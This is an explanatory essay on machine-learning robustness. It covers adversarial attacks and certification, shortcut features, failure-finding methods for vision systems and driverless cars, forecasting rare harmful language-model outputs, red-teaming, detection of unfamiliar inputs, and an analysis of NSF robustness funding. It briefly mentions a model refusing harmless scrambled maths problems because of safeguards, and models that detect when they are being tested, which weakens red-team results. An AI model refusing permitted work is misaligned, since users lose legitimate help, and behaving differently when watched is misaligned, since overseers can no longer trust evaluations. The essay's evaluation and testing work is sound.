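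A defence can score well by accident if it hides the gradients that an attack follows but leaves the inputs that cause errors. An attacker who searches another way can still find those inputs. Adversarial training has held up much better. Mądry and colleagues measured 45.8 percent accuracy under attack in 2017, and years of stronger attacks have lowered that figure by less than two points.

### Guarantees from randomised smoothing

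A mathematical proof can replace the search for stronger attacks, but only for a stated set of changes to the input. Some methods build the proof by analysing the network itself. One network on the leaderboard has a proven accuracy of 32.24 percent and an accuracy under attack of 32.64 percent, so its true robustness lies between these figures. However, it classifies only 44.73 percent of ordinary pictures correctly. Cohen and colleagues reported in 2019 that exact methods of this kind had not worked on networks beyond a moderate size.

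They used randomised smoothing, which works with a classifier of any size. It adds random noise with standard deviation σ to many copies of a picture, classifies every copy and returns the most common answer. Let p_A be the probability of the most common answer and p_B that of the runner-up. Cohen and colleagues proved that the answer can't change as long as the attacker's change is shorter than

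R = (σ/2) × [Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B)].

With σ = 0.5, p_A = 0.9 and p_B = 0.1, this gives

R = 0.25 × (1.28 + 1.28) = 0.64.

The length of a change to an image is the square root of the sum of the squared changes to its pixel values, with brightness measured from 0 to 1. A change of length 0.64 could move one value by 163 of the 255 levels, or 100 values by 16 levels each.

The proof uses the worst classifier compatible with the two probabilities. With only two classes, this classifier's boundary is flat and perpendicular to the attacker's change. A change of length d reduces the original answer's share of the noisy copies from 90 percent to Φ(1.28 − d/0.5). The share is 75 percent at d = 0.3 and 50 percent at d = 0.64, where the answer loses its majority. Cohen and colleagues also proved that these probabilities alone are not enough to guarantee a larger radius.

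Nobody can calculate the probabilities exactly for a neural network, so the team estimated them from 100,000 noisy copies of each picture. This took 110 seconds per ImageNet picture and left at most a 0.1 percent chance that a certificate was wrong. Ordinary predictions need far fewer copies, but the system gives no answer when the vote is too close, and an attacker may be able to cause this.

On ImageNet, the team's classifier labelled 49 percent of test pictures correctly with a certified radius of at least 0.5, and 67 percent correctly if the radius is ignored. More noise allowed larger radii but lowered accuracy, and at a radius of 3 the best certified accuracy was 12 percent.

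Hedayatnia, Tavassolipour and colleagues (2025), in *Robustifying Diffusion-Denoised Smoothing Against Covariate Shift*, used an image-generating model to remove most of the noise from pictures before classifying them. The cleaned pictures differed from normal ones, which is a covariate shift, so they trained the classifier on the worst cases they could find. They raised certified accuracy at a radius of 0.5 to 74 percent, and accuracy on ordinary pictures was 79 percent. They tested on only 100 pictures, so the margin of error is about nine points.

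A certificate covers every change within its radius, including attacks not yet invented. It guarantees that these changes won't alter the answer, but not that the answer is correct. It also leaves out many changes that people would consider minor. Brightening a whole ImageNet picture by 8 levels is a change of length 12, far outside a radius of 0.64. Even on a small CIFAR-10 picture, a change of 8 levels in every value has length 1.74, so a radius of 0.64 would not cover the leaderboard's attacks.

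*An Overview and Prospective Outlook on Robust Training and Certification* (2022) describes work that uses other kinds of noise to certify regions of different shapes, and results showing limits on what smoothing can achieve. Certified accuracy is an average over test pictures from a familiar source. At a new hospital, the method could still issue a valid certificate for each picture, but more of the certified answers might be wrong.

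### Language models

Nasr, Carlini and colleagues reported in 2025 that stronger attacks also defeated most of the published language-model defences they examined. Training large language models is already very expensive, and adversarial training would make it more so. Bartoldson and colleagues mention that some researchers doubt whether making models this large robust is practical or even possible, given how much it takes to make a CIFAR-10 classifier moderately robust.

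According to Bengio and colleagues, several companies released models with extra safeguards in 2025 because tests could not rule out that the models would help novices develop biological weapons. Safeguards can block harmless requests, which may be why Claude Opus 4.6 refused to answer scrambled mathematics problems. Adversarial robustness remains an open problem and is one of the three research priorities of DARPA's *AI Forge*, a US defence research programme.

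### Whether resistance to attack helps with accidental shift

The evidence from natural shifts is mostly discouraging. In the tests by Taori and colleagues, resistance to attack hardly correlated with effective robustness on the rebuilt ImageNet, and adversarially trained networks were less accurate than ordinary ones on neighbouring video frames. On a second set of video frames, their accuracy was also lower, by 0.7 points, even though their effective robustness averaged 4.9 points.

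*Optimism in the Face of Adversity* (2020) points to a difference that may explain this. Researchers can define an attack precisely by specifying the set S of allowed changes, but distribution shift is more abstract. Adversarial training prepares a network for the changes in S, but nobody knows how to define a set that contains the differences between two hospitals.

However, Hendrycks, Dorundo and colleagues (2020) found in *The Many Faces of Robustness* that improvements on artificial tests can carry over to real shifts. Training on artificially altered images helped with changes in texture and fine image detail, but not with some other changes, such as in geographic location. No method they tested helped consistently. Their results concern artificial alterations in general, so they are only indirect evidence about adversarial training.

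Alhamoud, Hammoud and colleagues (2022), in *Generalizability of Adversarial Robustness Under Distribution Shifts*, trained robust models on several kinds of images and attacked them on a kind not used in training. Both measured and certified resistance to attack carried over. This is encouraging for defending models against attacks in new settings, but it doesn't show that adversarial training makes them more accurate there.

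A more fundamental reason to connect attacks with accidental shifts is that both may exploit the same weakness. In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019) argue that ordinary data contain many patterns that predict the label but can be reversed by a tiny change to the input. For an input x with a label y of +1 or −1, a feature f is useful if the average of y × f(x) is above zero. It is robust if that average stays above zero even after an attacker has made the worst allowed change to every input. Ordinary training rewards only usefulness, so a network learns fragile features along with robust ones.

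To test this, Ilyas and colleagues altered each training picture slightly so that an ordinary network gave it a different label, then treated that label as correct. A picture of a dog might be labelled "cat" while still looking like a dog to people. A new network trained only on these apparently mislabelled pictures did well on the unaltered test set. The tiny changes must therefore have contained patterns that help to identify cats. This also explains why an attack designed for one network often works on another, because both have probably learned the same patterns.

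The team also built a training set that kept mainly the features used by an adversarially trained network. A network trained on it in the ordinary way had some resistance to attack. *Adversarial Examples and the Deeper Riddle of Induction* (2020) notes that removing the fragile features also lowered accuracy on natural images, which fits the drop in accuracy seen in adversarial training.

Crawford, Khanna and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal*, repeated these experiments and found only slight resistance. Under changes of up to 8 levels, ordinary training on the special data gave 2.0 percent accuracy, compared with 61.6 percent for adversarial training. They suggest that the special data still contained fragile features.

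They also showed that fragile features are not the only cause of adversarial examples. They tested altered pictures on four more copies of the attacked network, trained from different random seeds. Some changes also affected the copies, as the theory predicts, but others exploited a quirk of one network. When they deliberately produced changes of the second kind, ordinary cropping, rotation and recolouring restored the right answer about 86 percent of the time. Weak attacks often exploited such quirks, while stronger attacks mostly used features of the data. Ilyas and colleagues had allowed for other causes, so the finding limits their theory without refuting it.

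If the theory is largely right, an attack can reveal that a model relies on fragile patterns before anyone has data from a new setting. But small changes to an input often don't disrupt the shortcuts that fail in practice. Changing every value in a leaf photograph by 8 levels doesn't make a laboratory background look like a field, so a classifier that relies on the background could resist the attack and still fail outdoors. Adversarial training might even increase its reliance on the background if the signs of disease are faint enough for small changes to hide them.

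## Finding failure modes before deployment and unfamiliar inputs after it

Small adversarial changes don't expose every shortcut, so developers need other ways to find failures, ideally before anyone depends on the system. Finding rare failures by running the system under realistic conditions and counting errors takes an impractical number of runs, so researchers have developed ways to search for them. No search finds every failure, so a deployed system also needs a way to detect unfamiliar inputs.

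### What a clean record proves

Suppose a system fails with probability p on each trial, independently of the others. It gets through n trials without a failure with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. At 95 percent confidence, the highest failure rate compatible with a clean record is the p that makes this probability 5 percent:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p ≈ 3/n when n is large.

If a system completes n independent trials without a failure, its failure rate is below about 3/n with 95 percent confidence. The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is −2.996. After 300 trials without a failure, the rate could still be as high as 1 percent, and ruling out a rate of one in a million at the same confidence takes three million such trials.

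Kalra and Paddock (2016) applied this reasoning to driverless cars in *Driving to Safety*, a report from the RAND Corporation, a US research institute. American roads had 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles driven in 2013. Driverless cars would have to cover about 275 million miles (3/0.0000000109) without a death to show with 95 percent confidence that their death rate is no higher. A test fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would need 12.5 years to cover that distance.

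This is the best case, because it assumes that nobody dies. If the cars were as dangerous as human drivers, measuring their fatality rate to within 20 percent would take 8.8 billion miles and about 96 deaths. Safer cars would need more miles, since there would be fewer deaths to count. Injuries are about 70 times as common as deaths, so roughly four million miles without one would be enough to show that the cars match the human injury rate. RAND's *With Driverless Cars, How Safe Is Safe Enough?* (2016) adds that it may be impossible to measure the safety of these cars accurately until many of them are on the roads.

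Waymo reports 271.3 million miles without a human driver through June 2026. It gives no separate figure for deaths because it has not yet driven enough for a statistically significant comparison. It has driven enough to compare more common outcomes, and reports 95 percent fewer crashes with serious injuries or deaths than human drivers would have had over the same distance in the same areas.

The 3/n rule also assumes that the failure rate stays the same. Waymo's total combines many versions of its software, and none of the cities in the comparison gets much snow. The record is therefore little evidence of how the cars would drive in a snowstorm, however many miles it covers.

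### Finding what the errors have in common

Counting errors doesn't show what causes them. *Domino* (Eyuboglu, Varma et al., 2022) describes networks that detect a collapsed lung by recognizing the drain used to treat it, and so often make mistakes on patients without a drain. A developer could check accuracy on these patients, but only after suspecting that drains matter, and hospital records may not note which X-rays show them.

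Slice discovery automates the search for such groups, called slices. Domino, one such method, starts with a trained classifier and a set of labelled examples, and works in three steps.

First, it uses a model such as CLIP to turn each example into a list of numbers, z. Pictures and phrases with similar meanings get similar numbers.

Next, it sorts the examples into groups. It assumes that every example belongs to one of several hidden groups, and looks for the groups that maximise

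Σᵢ log Σⱼ P(j) × P(zᵢ | j) × [P(yᵢ | j) × P(ŷᵢ | j)]^γ,

where j is a group, y is the correct label and ŷ is the classifier's answer. If γ is zero, only the content of the pictures matters. A larger γ favours groups that share the same kind of error, such as sick patients whom the classifier labels healthy.

Finally, Domino describes each group in words. It averages the numbers for the group, subtracts the average for all inputs with the group's most common label, and picks the phrase that best matches the remainder. For example, if a bird detector wrongly reports birds in pictures of empty sky, subtracting the average of all birdless pictures should leave something close to "sky".

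To test Domino, Eyuboglu and colleagues built 1,235 cases with a known weak group, using photographs, chest X-rays and recordings of brain activity. Some groups were rare in the training data, some contained examples on which a shortcut failed, and others had many wrong labels. Domino found the known group in 36 percent of cases, 12 percentage points more than earlier methods. On photographs, its top-ranked phrase named the group correctly in 35 to 41 percent of cases, depending on the kind of group, and the right name was in its top ten about half the time.

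Domino therefore missed the known group in nearly two-thirds of cases. Some of these misses may be harmless, because Domino may have found other groups on which the network performs poorly. On groups that contradict a shortcut, Domino's sorting step did worse than simply dividing the photographs by their correct label and the classifier's answer.

The method also cannot find failures that do not occur in the labelled data. A developer who ran it only on laboratory photographs of leaves would not learn from it that the classifier fails on photographs taken in the field. Eyuboglu and colleagues warn that such tools could give developers a false sense of security, and advise using them alongside ordinary tests on representative data.

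### Testing one ability at a time

A developer can also decide in advance which abilities a system should have and test each one separately. *Beyond Accuracy* (Ribeiro, Wu and colleagues, 2020) brought this practice from software engineering to language processing with a tool called CheckList. The user lists abilities, such as handling negation or recognising names, and writes up to three kinds of test for each.

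A minimum functionality test uses simple sentences with known answers. An invariance test changes the input in a way that should not affect the answer, such as replacing one city's name with another in an airline review. A directional test changes the input in a way that should move the answer in a particular direction. For example, adding an insult to a review should not make the system rate it more positively. Invariance and directional tests don't need correct labels, because they compare the system's answers before and after the change. Testers can turn one idea into hundreds of sentences by writing a template and filling in its blanks with different words.

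Three commercial systems that judge whether a text is positive or negative got at least 90 percent of one set of sentences wrong. These sentences ended by negating a negative expectation, such as "I thought the plane would be awful, but it wasn't." Those systems are long out of date, but the result shows that a good average score can hide the lack of a basic ability. In a small trial, people who used CheckList found almost three times as many bugs as people who didn't.

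*Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part I* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) proposes a similar test for driverless cars, modelled on the human driving test. It cites a study in which over 90 percent of automated vehicle crashes involved neither unusual road conditions nor dangerous behaviour beforehand. This is a good reason to test ordinary abilities as well as rare emergencies.

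*Part II* (2026) tested Autoware.Universe, an open-source driving system, on 14 abilities in a simulator, and it passed six. It responded correctly to traffic lights in every run, but hit the pedestrian in 79 percent of runs where one crossed outside a crosswalk. One collision was enough to fail an ability, so the system failed unprotected left turns even though fewer than 3 percent of those runs ended in a crash.

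Passing such a test proves less than failing it. A Tesla running Full Self-Driving software passed all ten cases that the team tried on a real track, but ten successes are too few to rule out a high failure rate. A checklist also covers only the abilities its writers thought to include.

### Searching a simulator for likely failures

A simulator can test a system in situations that nobody listed, but if it copies ordinary traffic, it will spend nearly all its time on uneventful trips. Adaptive stress testing and importance sampling both make failures more frequent in simulation, but for different purposes.

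Suppose a simulated car can crash in two ways. Another driver cuts in sharply on one trip in 1,000 and brakes hard after one in 100 of these cut-ins, causing a crash. The car's radar fails on one trip in 10,000, and one in 100 of these failures causes a crash because a pedestrian is crossing at that moment. The cut-in crash happens on one trip in 100,000 and the radar crash on one trip in a million. By the 3/n rule, a tester would need about 270,000 ordinary trips for a 95 percent chance of seeing at least one crash.

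Adaptive stress testing looks for the most likely way to fail. Ritchie Lee, Mykel Kochenderfer and colleagues introduced it in 2015 to test a system that keeps aircraft from colliding. A search program controls the surroundings and learns by reinforcement. It earns a reward for causing a failure and pays a penalty for each unlikely event it uses, so it looks for a failure with the highest possible value of

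Σₜ log p(event at step t).

In the example, both sequences end in a crash, but the cut-in is ten times as likely as the radar failure, so a successful search would return the cut-in. This result gives the developer a failure to repair but doesn't measure how often the car crashes overall.

Importance sampling does measure a rate. Suppose the tester adds a cut-in to half of all trips and makes half of the cut-ins end in hard braking. About 250 of 1,000 simulated trips now crash. To correct for the staging, each crash counts p/q times, where p is the natural probability of the events and q their probability in the simulator:

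(1/1,000 × 1/100) / (1/2 × 1/2) = 0.00004.

The estimated crash rate is 250 × 0.00004 / 1,000, or one in 100,000, which is correct for cut-ins. The margin of error is about 11 percent of the estimate, and it would take about 33 million ordinary trips to match that precision.

The estimate almost certainly leaves out the radar crash, because the tester did not make radar failures more common and 1,000 trips are too few for one to happen naturally. The omission is small here, but if radar crashes were the more common kind, the estimate would be far too low and still look precise.

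Liu and colleagues used importance sampling in a simulated town where other drivers sometimes make dangerous moves at critical moments. To check that the ordinary traffic was realistic, they measured how often simulated human drivers crashed and found a rate of 2.93 crashes per million miles, close to the 3.00 in Michigan's records. From about 3,500 laps, they estimated that the self-driving software Autoware.Universe would crash about 3,000 times per million miles, roughly 1,000 times the human rate.

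The search also found failures that the team had not been looking for. In one small roundabout, the car sometimes planned a new path around a merging vehicle and then got stuck. This happened only when the two vehicles were in a particular relative position, so a fixed list of scenarios would probably have missed it. In other cases, the car had the right of way, did not yield to aggressive drivers, and crashed.

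However, the team gave the software the true positions of all other road users instead of camera images, so the test could find bad decisions but not failures to recognise something unfamiliar. The results are also weak evidence about commercial cars, whose software may be much better than Autoware.Universe.

### Forecasting rare behaviour from a small sample

Language models handle billions of requests a day, while a typical test has hundreds or thousands. A model that gives 1,000 harmless answers in a test could still give harmful ones to 0.3 percent of requests, or three million in every billion.

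*Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong et al., 2025) gets more information out of each test query by measuring its elicitation probability, the chance that the model's answer shows the unwanted behaviour. A model's answer to the same query varies between attempts, so one harmless answer doesn't show whether that chance is one in 50 or one in a billion. The researchers measured it either by sampling many answers or, with less computation, by calculating the probability that the model would produce one particular harmful answer.

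They then looked at how the highest elicitation probabilities grow with the number of queries. Let Q(n) be the level that only one query in n exceeds. Under fairly general conditions, extreme value theory, the mathematics of unusually large values, suggests that

−log(−log Q(n)) = A + B × log n

for large n, where A and B are constants. In other words, −log Q(n) shrinks by the same factor each time n grows tenfold. The team estimated the two constants from the ten highest probabilities in the test.

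For example, suppose −log Q(n) is 10 for one query in 100 and 7 for one in 1,000, which are elicitation probabilities of about 0.005 and 0.09 percent. If it keeps shrinking by a factor of 0.7 with each tenfold increase in n, it will be 4.9 for one query in 10,000 and 3.4 for one in 100,000, which are probabilities of about 0.7 and 3 percent. A test of 1,000 queries might produce no harmful answer, but based on the forecast, a larger sample would probably contain queries that are much more likely to elicit one.

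Jones and colleagues tested the method on requests for instructions to make dangerous chemical and biological substances. When they used 900 queries to forecast the highest elicitation probability among 90,000, 86 percent of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value, compared with 72 percent across all the sample sizes they tried. Their method underestimated the risk 34 percent of the time, while a simpler method that fitted a standard curve to all the queries underestimated it 72 percent of the time. Underestimates are more dangerous than overestimates because they could lead a company to release a model it should have held back.

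Small risks can also add up over many queries. If each of 300,000 queries has a one in 100,000 chance of producing a harmful answer, the chance that at least one does is 95 percent.

Jones and colleagues assume in their forecasts that later queries come from the same source as the test queries. They did not study distribution shift, and they note that attackers may adapt to the model and users may find new uses for it. They checked their forecasts only up to about a thousand times the size of the test, far short of billions of queries.

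### Red-teaming as organised search

Red-teaming is an organised search for a system's failures, in which people or other AI models try to make it misbehave. A team decides which behaviours would be harmful and who might cause them, divides the possibilities among its members, and records what it tried and what happened. Developers then fix the failures, and the team searches again.

A good red team finds failures much faster than random sampling, but its success rate doesn't show how often those failures would happen in normal use. Jones and colleagues point out that deliberate searches can find behaviours too rare to matter and miss common ones by testing the wrong inputs. When a red team finds nothing, a better search might still find failures, as with failed attacks. Finding nothing is even weaker evidence of robustness if the model can detect that it is being tested.

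Forecasts can help a red team decide where to search. Jones and colleagues used them to choose between a cheap model and a more expensive one for automatically generating test queries on a fixed budget. The forecasts were right about which model would be more productive 63 percent of the time, compared with 54 percent for always choosing the model that won more often. When the two options differed by more than a factor of 100, the forecasts were right 79 percent of the time.

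Many teams depend on free software for such tests, and most of it is no longer actively developed. Owotogbe and colleagues found 28 open-source tools for testing robustness, of which only five had changed in the 180 days before January 21, 2026. The typical tool lasted about three years and five months before it first went 180 days without a change. An inactive tool may still work, but it won't include newer attacks and may stop running when other software changes. Most of the tools were built for attacks on deep learning models, and few supported large language models.

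### Recognising unfamiliar inputs in use

Because tests will miss some failures, safety engineers also monitor systems after deployment. Hodge and colleagues describe out-of-distribution detection as a way to notice when the assumptions behind a safety claim no longer hold. They add that developers need to plan for alarms, including what the system should do immediately and how to correct the underlying problem.

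The simplest detector uses the classifier's own confidence. A classifier gives each label k a score f_k and converts the scores into probabilities:

p_k = exp(f_k) / Σⱼ exp(f_j).

The detector flags an input if the highest probability is low. But the probabilities always add up to 1, even if the input is a fox and the only labels are "dog" and "cat". Scores of 12 and 9 give 95 percent confidence, and so do scores of 3 and 0, because the probabilities depend only on the difference between the two scores.

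An energy score keeps the information that this conversion loses. It is

E(x) = −log Σⱼ exp(f_j),

which is about −12 for the first pair of scores and −3 for the second. A higher energy suggests an unfamiliar input. Weitang Liu and colleagues (2020), in *Energy-based Out-of-distribution Detection*, compared the two methods on a network trained on CIFAR-10. With each detector set to accept 95 percent of familiar images, the share of foreign images that it wrongly accepted was 51 percent using confidence and 33 percent using energy.

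Distance scores measure how far an input lies from the training data. They usually compare the features that a network computes, because raw pixels are a poor guide to what a picture shows. If z is the list of features, μ the average for the nearest class and Σ the matrix that describes how the features vary together, a common choice is

d² = (z − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (z − μ).

This method counts a deviation as large if it lies in a direction in which familiar examples vary little. It fails when the network has learned features that leave out whatever makes an input unusual, because the input's features then look normal.

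All three scores can also miss errors on familiar inputs. If a model has failed to learn a common traffic sign, pictures of that sign may closely resemble the training data, so a distance score would not flag them.

False alarms are another problem when unfamiliar inputs are rare. Suppose a detector flags 95 percent of unfamiliar inputs and 5 percent of familiar ones, and one input in 1,000 is unfamiliar. Only about 2 percent of its alarms are then correct. If a clinic sent a patient to a specialist after every alarm, as the Thai eye clinics did after rejected photographs, nearly all of those trips would be unnecessary.

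### Foreign images that look more likely than familiar ones

Generative models can also miss unfamiliar inputs, even though they seem better suited to detecting them. They learn the distribution of the training data and can estimate how likely any input is, so an unfamiliar input should get a low likelihood. In *Do Deep Generative Models Know What They Don't Know?* (Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues, 2019), however, models trained on CIFAR-10's pictures of animals and vehicles gave higher likelihoods to photographs of house numbers than to new pictures from CIFAR-10. Models trained on house numbers did not give higher likelihoods to CIFAR-10 pictures.

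Part of their explanation is that the house-number pictures vary less and cluster near the middle of the range that CIFAR-10 covers. A simplified case shows why this matters. Suppose a familiar picture consists of 3,072 independent values, each from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The logarithm of its probability density is

constant − ½ × (sum of the squared values).

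The sum is about 3,072 for a familiar picture. If foreign pictures have the same mean but half the standard deviation, their sum is about 768, so their log density is higher by ½ × (3,072 − 768) = 1,152. Every typical foreign picture therefore has a far higher density than any typical familiar one, even though the familiar source would practically never produce it. The density is highest when every value is zero, but so few pictures lie near that point that the source almost never produces one.

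Flagging unusually high likelihoods as well as unusually low ones would solve the problem in this example, but would miss unfamiliar pictures whose likelihoods fall in the normal range.

Better scores can't remove every limit on detection. In *Is Out-of-Distribution Detection Learnable?*, Zhen Fang, Yixuan Li and colleagues (2022) proved that in some settings no method that learns only from familiar data can always approach the best possible detector. This can happen when familiar and unfamiliar inputs overlap. Suppose a blurred photograph could show either a familiar dog or an unfamiliar fox. The detector should accept the photograph if foxes are rare after deployment and reject it if they are common. The training data contain no foxes in either case, so the detector has to respond the same way in both and is wrong in one of them.

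The paper also proves that detection is learnable under certain conditions, so the result doesn't rule out useful detectors. But developers usually can't check conditions about unfamiliar inputs, because they haven't seen those inputs yet.

### Conformal prediction and its guarantee

Conformal prediction, which Vladimir Vovk and colleagues developed, lets a classifier indicate uncertainty by returning several possible labels, and guarantees how often the correct label will be among them.

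The method needs n labelled examples that played no part in training. The developer gives each one a score, such as 1 minus the probability the classifier gave to the correct label. To include the correct label 90 percent of the time, the developer sorts the scores from smallest to largest and uses the one at position 0.9 × (n + 1), rounded up, as the threshold. With 999 examples, that is the 900th score. For a new input, the system returns every label whose score is no higher than the threshold.

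If the new example comes from the same source as the others, its score is equally likely to fall at any position among all n + 1. The chance that it falls within the first 90 percent is at least 90 percent, so

P(correct label is in the set) ≥ 0.9.

This holds for any classifier, although a poor one will often have to return many labels.

The argument fails under distribution shift because the new score is no longer equally likely to fall in each position. In the earlier shortcut example, the background of a leaf photograph matched the label 95 percent of the time in training and 10 percent in use. Suppose a classifier always gives 95 percent probability to the label the background suggests. About 949 of 999 familiar examples then have a score of 0.05, so the threshold is 0.05 and the system returns only the background's label. That label is right 95 percent of the time on familiar data,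 which satisfies the guarantee, but only 10 percent of the time in use.

Under covariate shift, developers who know the importance weights can restore the guarantee by applying them to the scores. Weighting would not help with this shortcut, which involves a concept shift.

The guarantee also holds only on average over all inputs. In the same example, the set never includes the correct label when the background is misleading, even on familiar data. Prediction sets that include the correct label for 90 percent of a hospital's patients could include it much less often for a rare group.

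### How often discovered failures get fixed

Finding a failure is useful only if developers can repair it or avoid using the system where it occurs. On the Waterbirds dataset, retraining a model with more weight on a group it classified poorly greatly improved accuracy for that group, but recent studies of other systems show that how well a repair works depends heavily on the kind of failure.

Autoware's developers fixed the roundabout fault after Liu and colleagues reported it. The fault was an identifiable error in the planning software, so it was easier to repair than a learned behavior that depends on parameters throughout a neural network.

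Failures that come from a model's training are often harder to remove. *The Missing Primitive* (2026) sorted a language model's failures on mathematics problems by what the model lacked, then measured how many disappeared after further training with three methods. Most failures of every type remained. Training repaired 30 to 45 percent of failures where the model could both find and carry out the necessary step, 20 to 24 percent where it could carry out the step but hadn't found it, and 7 to 10 percent where it could do neither.

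Repairs to ordinary program code can work much better. *Blind to What They Can Fix* (2026) tested whether AI agents could repair programs they had written after a change in the programs' surroundings made them fail. In the video game Seaquest, three changes caused nearly all the failures, cutting the programs' performance to between 1 and 14 percent of its original level. Repairs brought it back to at least 68 percent for each change. The agents did about as well when told only that something was wrong as when given a report on how the program had run, which suggests that noticing the failure was a bigger obstacle than diagnosing it.

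But the repairs helped only with the change that had prompted them. In AppWorld, a simulation of everyday apps, repaired programs were correct on 48 percent of days under other changes, up from 47 percent before repair. Repairs by Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, seldom damaged a program's original behaviour, while repairs by open models often did.

A fix can also fail to solve the problem it targets. Waymo's cars entered closed freeway lanes again after the June 2026 recall. A developer therefore has to test a repaired system both on the original failure and on everything it could do before. Under the 3/n rule, a repaired system is a new system, so its count of trials without a failure restarts at zero.

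## The grant count behind the 6 percent figure

Much of the research on distribution shift, attacks and failure searches comes from universities, which rely partly on public grants. The National Science Foundation (NSF) had not published how much of its AI funding went to making AI trustworthy. In *Trust Issues*, the Federation of American Scientists (FAS), a Washington policy organisation, therefore estimated the share for NSF's computing directorate, CISE. FAS's staff profile *Liam Alexander* lists the study among the former policy associate's publications and dates it September 5, 2023.

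### Searching, sampling and sorting

NSF keeps a public database of its awards, with a title and an abstract for each. The federation's analysts searched it for CISE awards that matched any of nine terms: "artificial intelligence", "machine learning", "computer vision", "natural language processing", "reinforcement learning" and the abbreviations AI, ML, NLP and RL. They ran a separate search for each US fiscal year from 2018 to 2022, which together cover October 2017 to September 2022.

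Each search returned about 1,000 awards. Many had little to do with AI, because the analysts preferred including irrelevant awards to missing AI grants. Their search terms don't include "deep learning" or "neural network", so the searches may still have missed some. The number is probably small, since most abstracts about deep learning also mention machine learning. Missing grants would distort the shares only if their aims differed from those of the grants found.

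The analysts then randomly selected 100 awards from each year, for a total of 500 out of about 5,000. They read each award's title and abstract and assigned it a primary aim, and in some cases a second or third.

The analysts put grants that weren't about AI into a category called "other" and removed them, which left six categories. Four were areas of trustworthy AI: robustness and safety, interpretability, fairness, and privacy. The fifth, capabilities, covered projects that make AI better at some task, as well as general resources such as a university's computing cluster. The sixth, applications, covered projects that use existing AI methods to study something else, such as one that tests a climate hypothesis on rainfall and temperature records.

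In the fairness category, the analysts counted only work on the behaviour of models. Many abstracts described plans to include researchers from underrepresented groups, and counting those plans would have made the fairness share much harder to interpret.

### What counted as robustness

The robustness and safety category covered projects meant to help AI systems withstand distribution shifts and adversarial inputs, and to make them "more reliable in unfamiliar circumstances". Projects counted whether they improved existing systems or developed new techniques. The federation gives the example of a project to supply training data that leads a vision model to learn patterns that stay useful rather than spurious ones.

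Under this rule, grants to develop group DRO, randomised smoothing or a detector of unfamiliar inputs would all count as robustness. A grant to build a general model like CLIP would probably have been classed as capabilities, even though CLIP handled natural shifts unusually well. A grant for one of the methods in the DomainBed comparison would have counted as robustness, although none of them clearly beat ordinary training. The study therefore measures researchers' stated aims, which is a reasonable way to assess a funder's priorities but doesn't show how much the money improved robustness.

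### The shares of the four areas

The analysts estimated each area's share of the money that CISE awarded for AI research:

| Primary aim | Typical share (%) | Change from 2018 to 2022 |
|---|---|---|
| Robustness and safety | 6 | No clear trend |
| Interpretability | 2 | No substantial growth |
| Fairness | 2 | No clear trend |
| Privacy | Not stable | From under 1 to over 6 |
| All four | 10 to 15 | No clear trend |

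Robustness was the largest of the four over the whole period, but privacy was the largest in 2022, at more than 6 percent. Privacy's share began to grow around 2020, and the analysts could not determine why.

The study's summary reports that privacy rose from 0.1 to about 5 percent, but its detailed findings put the final figure above 6 percent. The difference matters little, because one average-sized grant would account for at least one percentage point of a year's sample.

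The 0.1 percent figure also shows that these are shares of grant money, not of the number of grants. Each year's sample has at most 100 AI grants, so a single grant would be at least 1 percent of the count.

About 18 percent of the money over the five years went to projects that focused at least partly on one of the four areas. This figure overstates spending on trustworthiness because it counts the whole value of a grant even if trustworthiness was only its third aim. The share of projects that were at least partly about robustness must be between the 6 percent with robustness as their main aim and this 18 percent.

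### How much could be luck

A random sample of grants has a margin of error for the same reason that a test set does. Calculating it requires the number of AI grants left after the analysts removed the others. Suppose, using invented counts, that 300 of the 500 grants were about AI and 18 of those were mainly about robustness.

These figures are at least plausible. If 300 of the 500 sampled awards concerned AI, CISE made about 600 AI awards a year. NSF's *FY 2027 Budget Request to Congress* (2026) gives the average research grant in the plan for 2025 as $192,400 a year for three years. At that size, 600 new grants a year would mean 1,800 running at once, which would cost about $346 million a year. NSF's *Artificial Intelligence (AI)*, a chapter of the budget request for 2026, lists CISE's AI spending as $342 million in the plan for 2024. The match is partly luck, since the average covers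 every field that NSF funds and leaves out large centres.

With 18 grants out of 300, the 95 percent confidence interval is about 4 to 9 percent. I used the Wilson formula, which works better than the usual approximation when a share is small. The interval doesn't depend much on the guess about how many of the 500 sampled grants were about AI. If only 200 were, it would be about 3.5 to 10 percent, and if 400 were, about 4 to 9. The sample included a tenth of all the awards, which makes the true margin about 5 percent narrower than these figures.

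The federation chose 100 awards a year because that was a manageable number to sort by hand, and it did not expect the results to shift massively if it had read two or three times as many. This is a fair judgement for the five-year figure. Tripling the sample would have roughly halved the margin of error, but a true share of 1 percent or 20 percent was already very unlikely.

The figures for single years are far less certain. With 60 AI grants a year, 6 percent is between three and four grants. If four grants in a year are for robustness, the confidence interval for that year's share is about 3 to 16 percent. Adding or removing one robustness grant of average size would change the share by 1.7 percentage points.

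The absence of a trend is weak evidence that robustness funding was steady. If the true share had doubled from 4 percent in 2018 to 8 percent in 2022, the samples would have contained two or three robustness grants in the first year and about five in the last, a difference that often arises by chance. The analysts would have needed about 290 AI grants from each year, nearly five times as many as in this illustration, to have an 80 percent chance of detecting such a doubling.

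Robustness probably received more grants than interpretability or fairness over the five years. The sample of 300 included 18 robustness grants and six interpretability grants, which puts interpretability at 2 percent, with an interval of about 1 to 4 percent. If the two were equally common, a split at least this uneven would occur in only about 2 percent of samples. The sample provides no similar basis for ranking interpretability against fairness.

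### What weighting by money does to the margin

All of these intervals treat grants as equal in value. Because the study measured shares of money, a large grant influences the result more than a small one, and the sample contains less information than its size suggests. A standard formula for the effective sample size is

n_eff = (Σᵢ wᵢ)² / Σᵢ wᵢ²,

where wᵢ is the value of grant i. If all grants are equal, n_eff is simply the number of grants. The more unequal they are, the smaller it gets.

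NSF's plan for 2025 gives some idea of the inequality. The average research grant was $192,400 a year, but the median was only $154,200, so a minority of large grants pulled up the average. If grant sizes follow a lognormal distribution, meaning that their logarithms follow a normal one, the formula reduces to

n_eff = n × (median / average)² = 300 × (154,200 / 192,400)² ≈ 193.

With 193 grants in place of 300, the interval for robustness widens to between about 3 and 10 percent.

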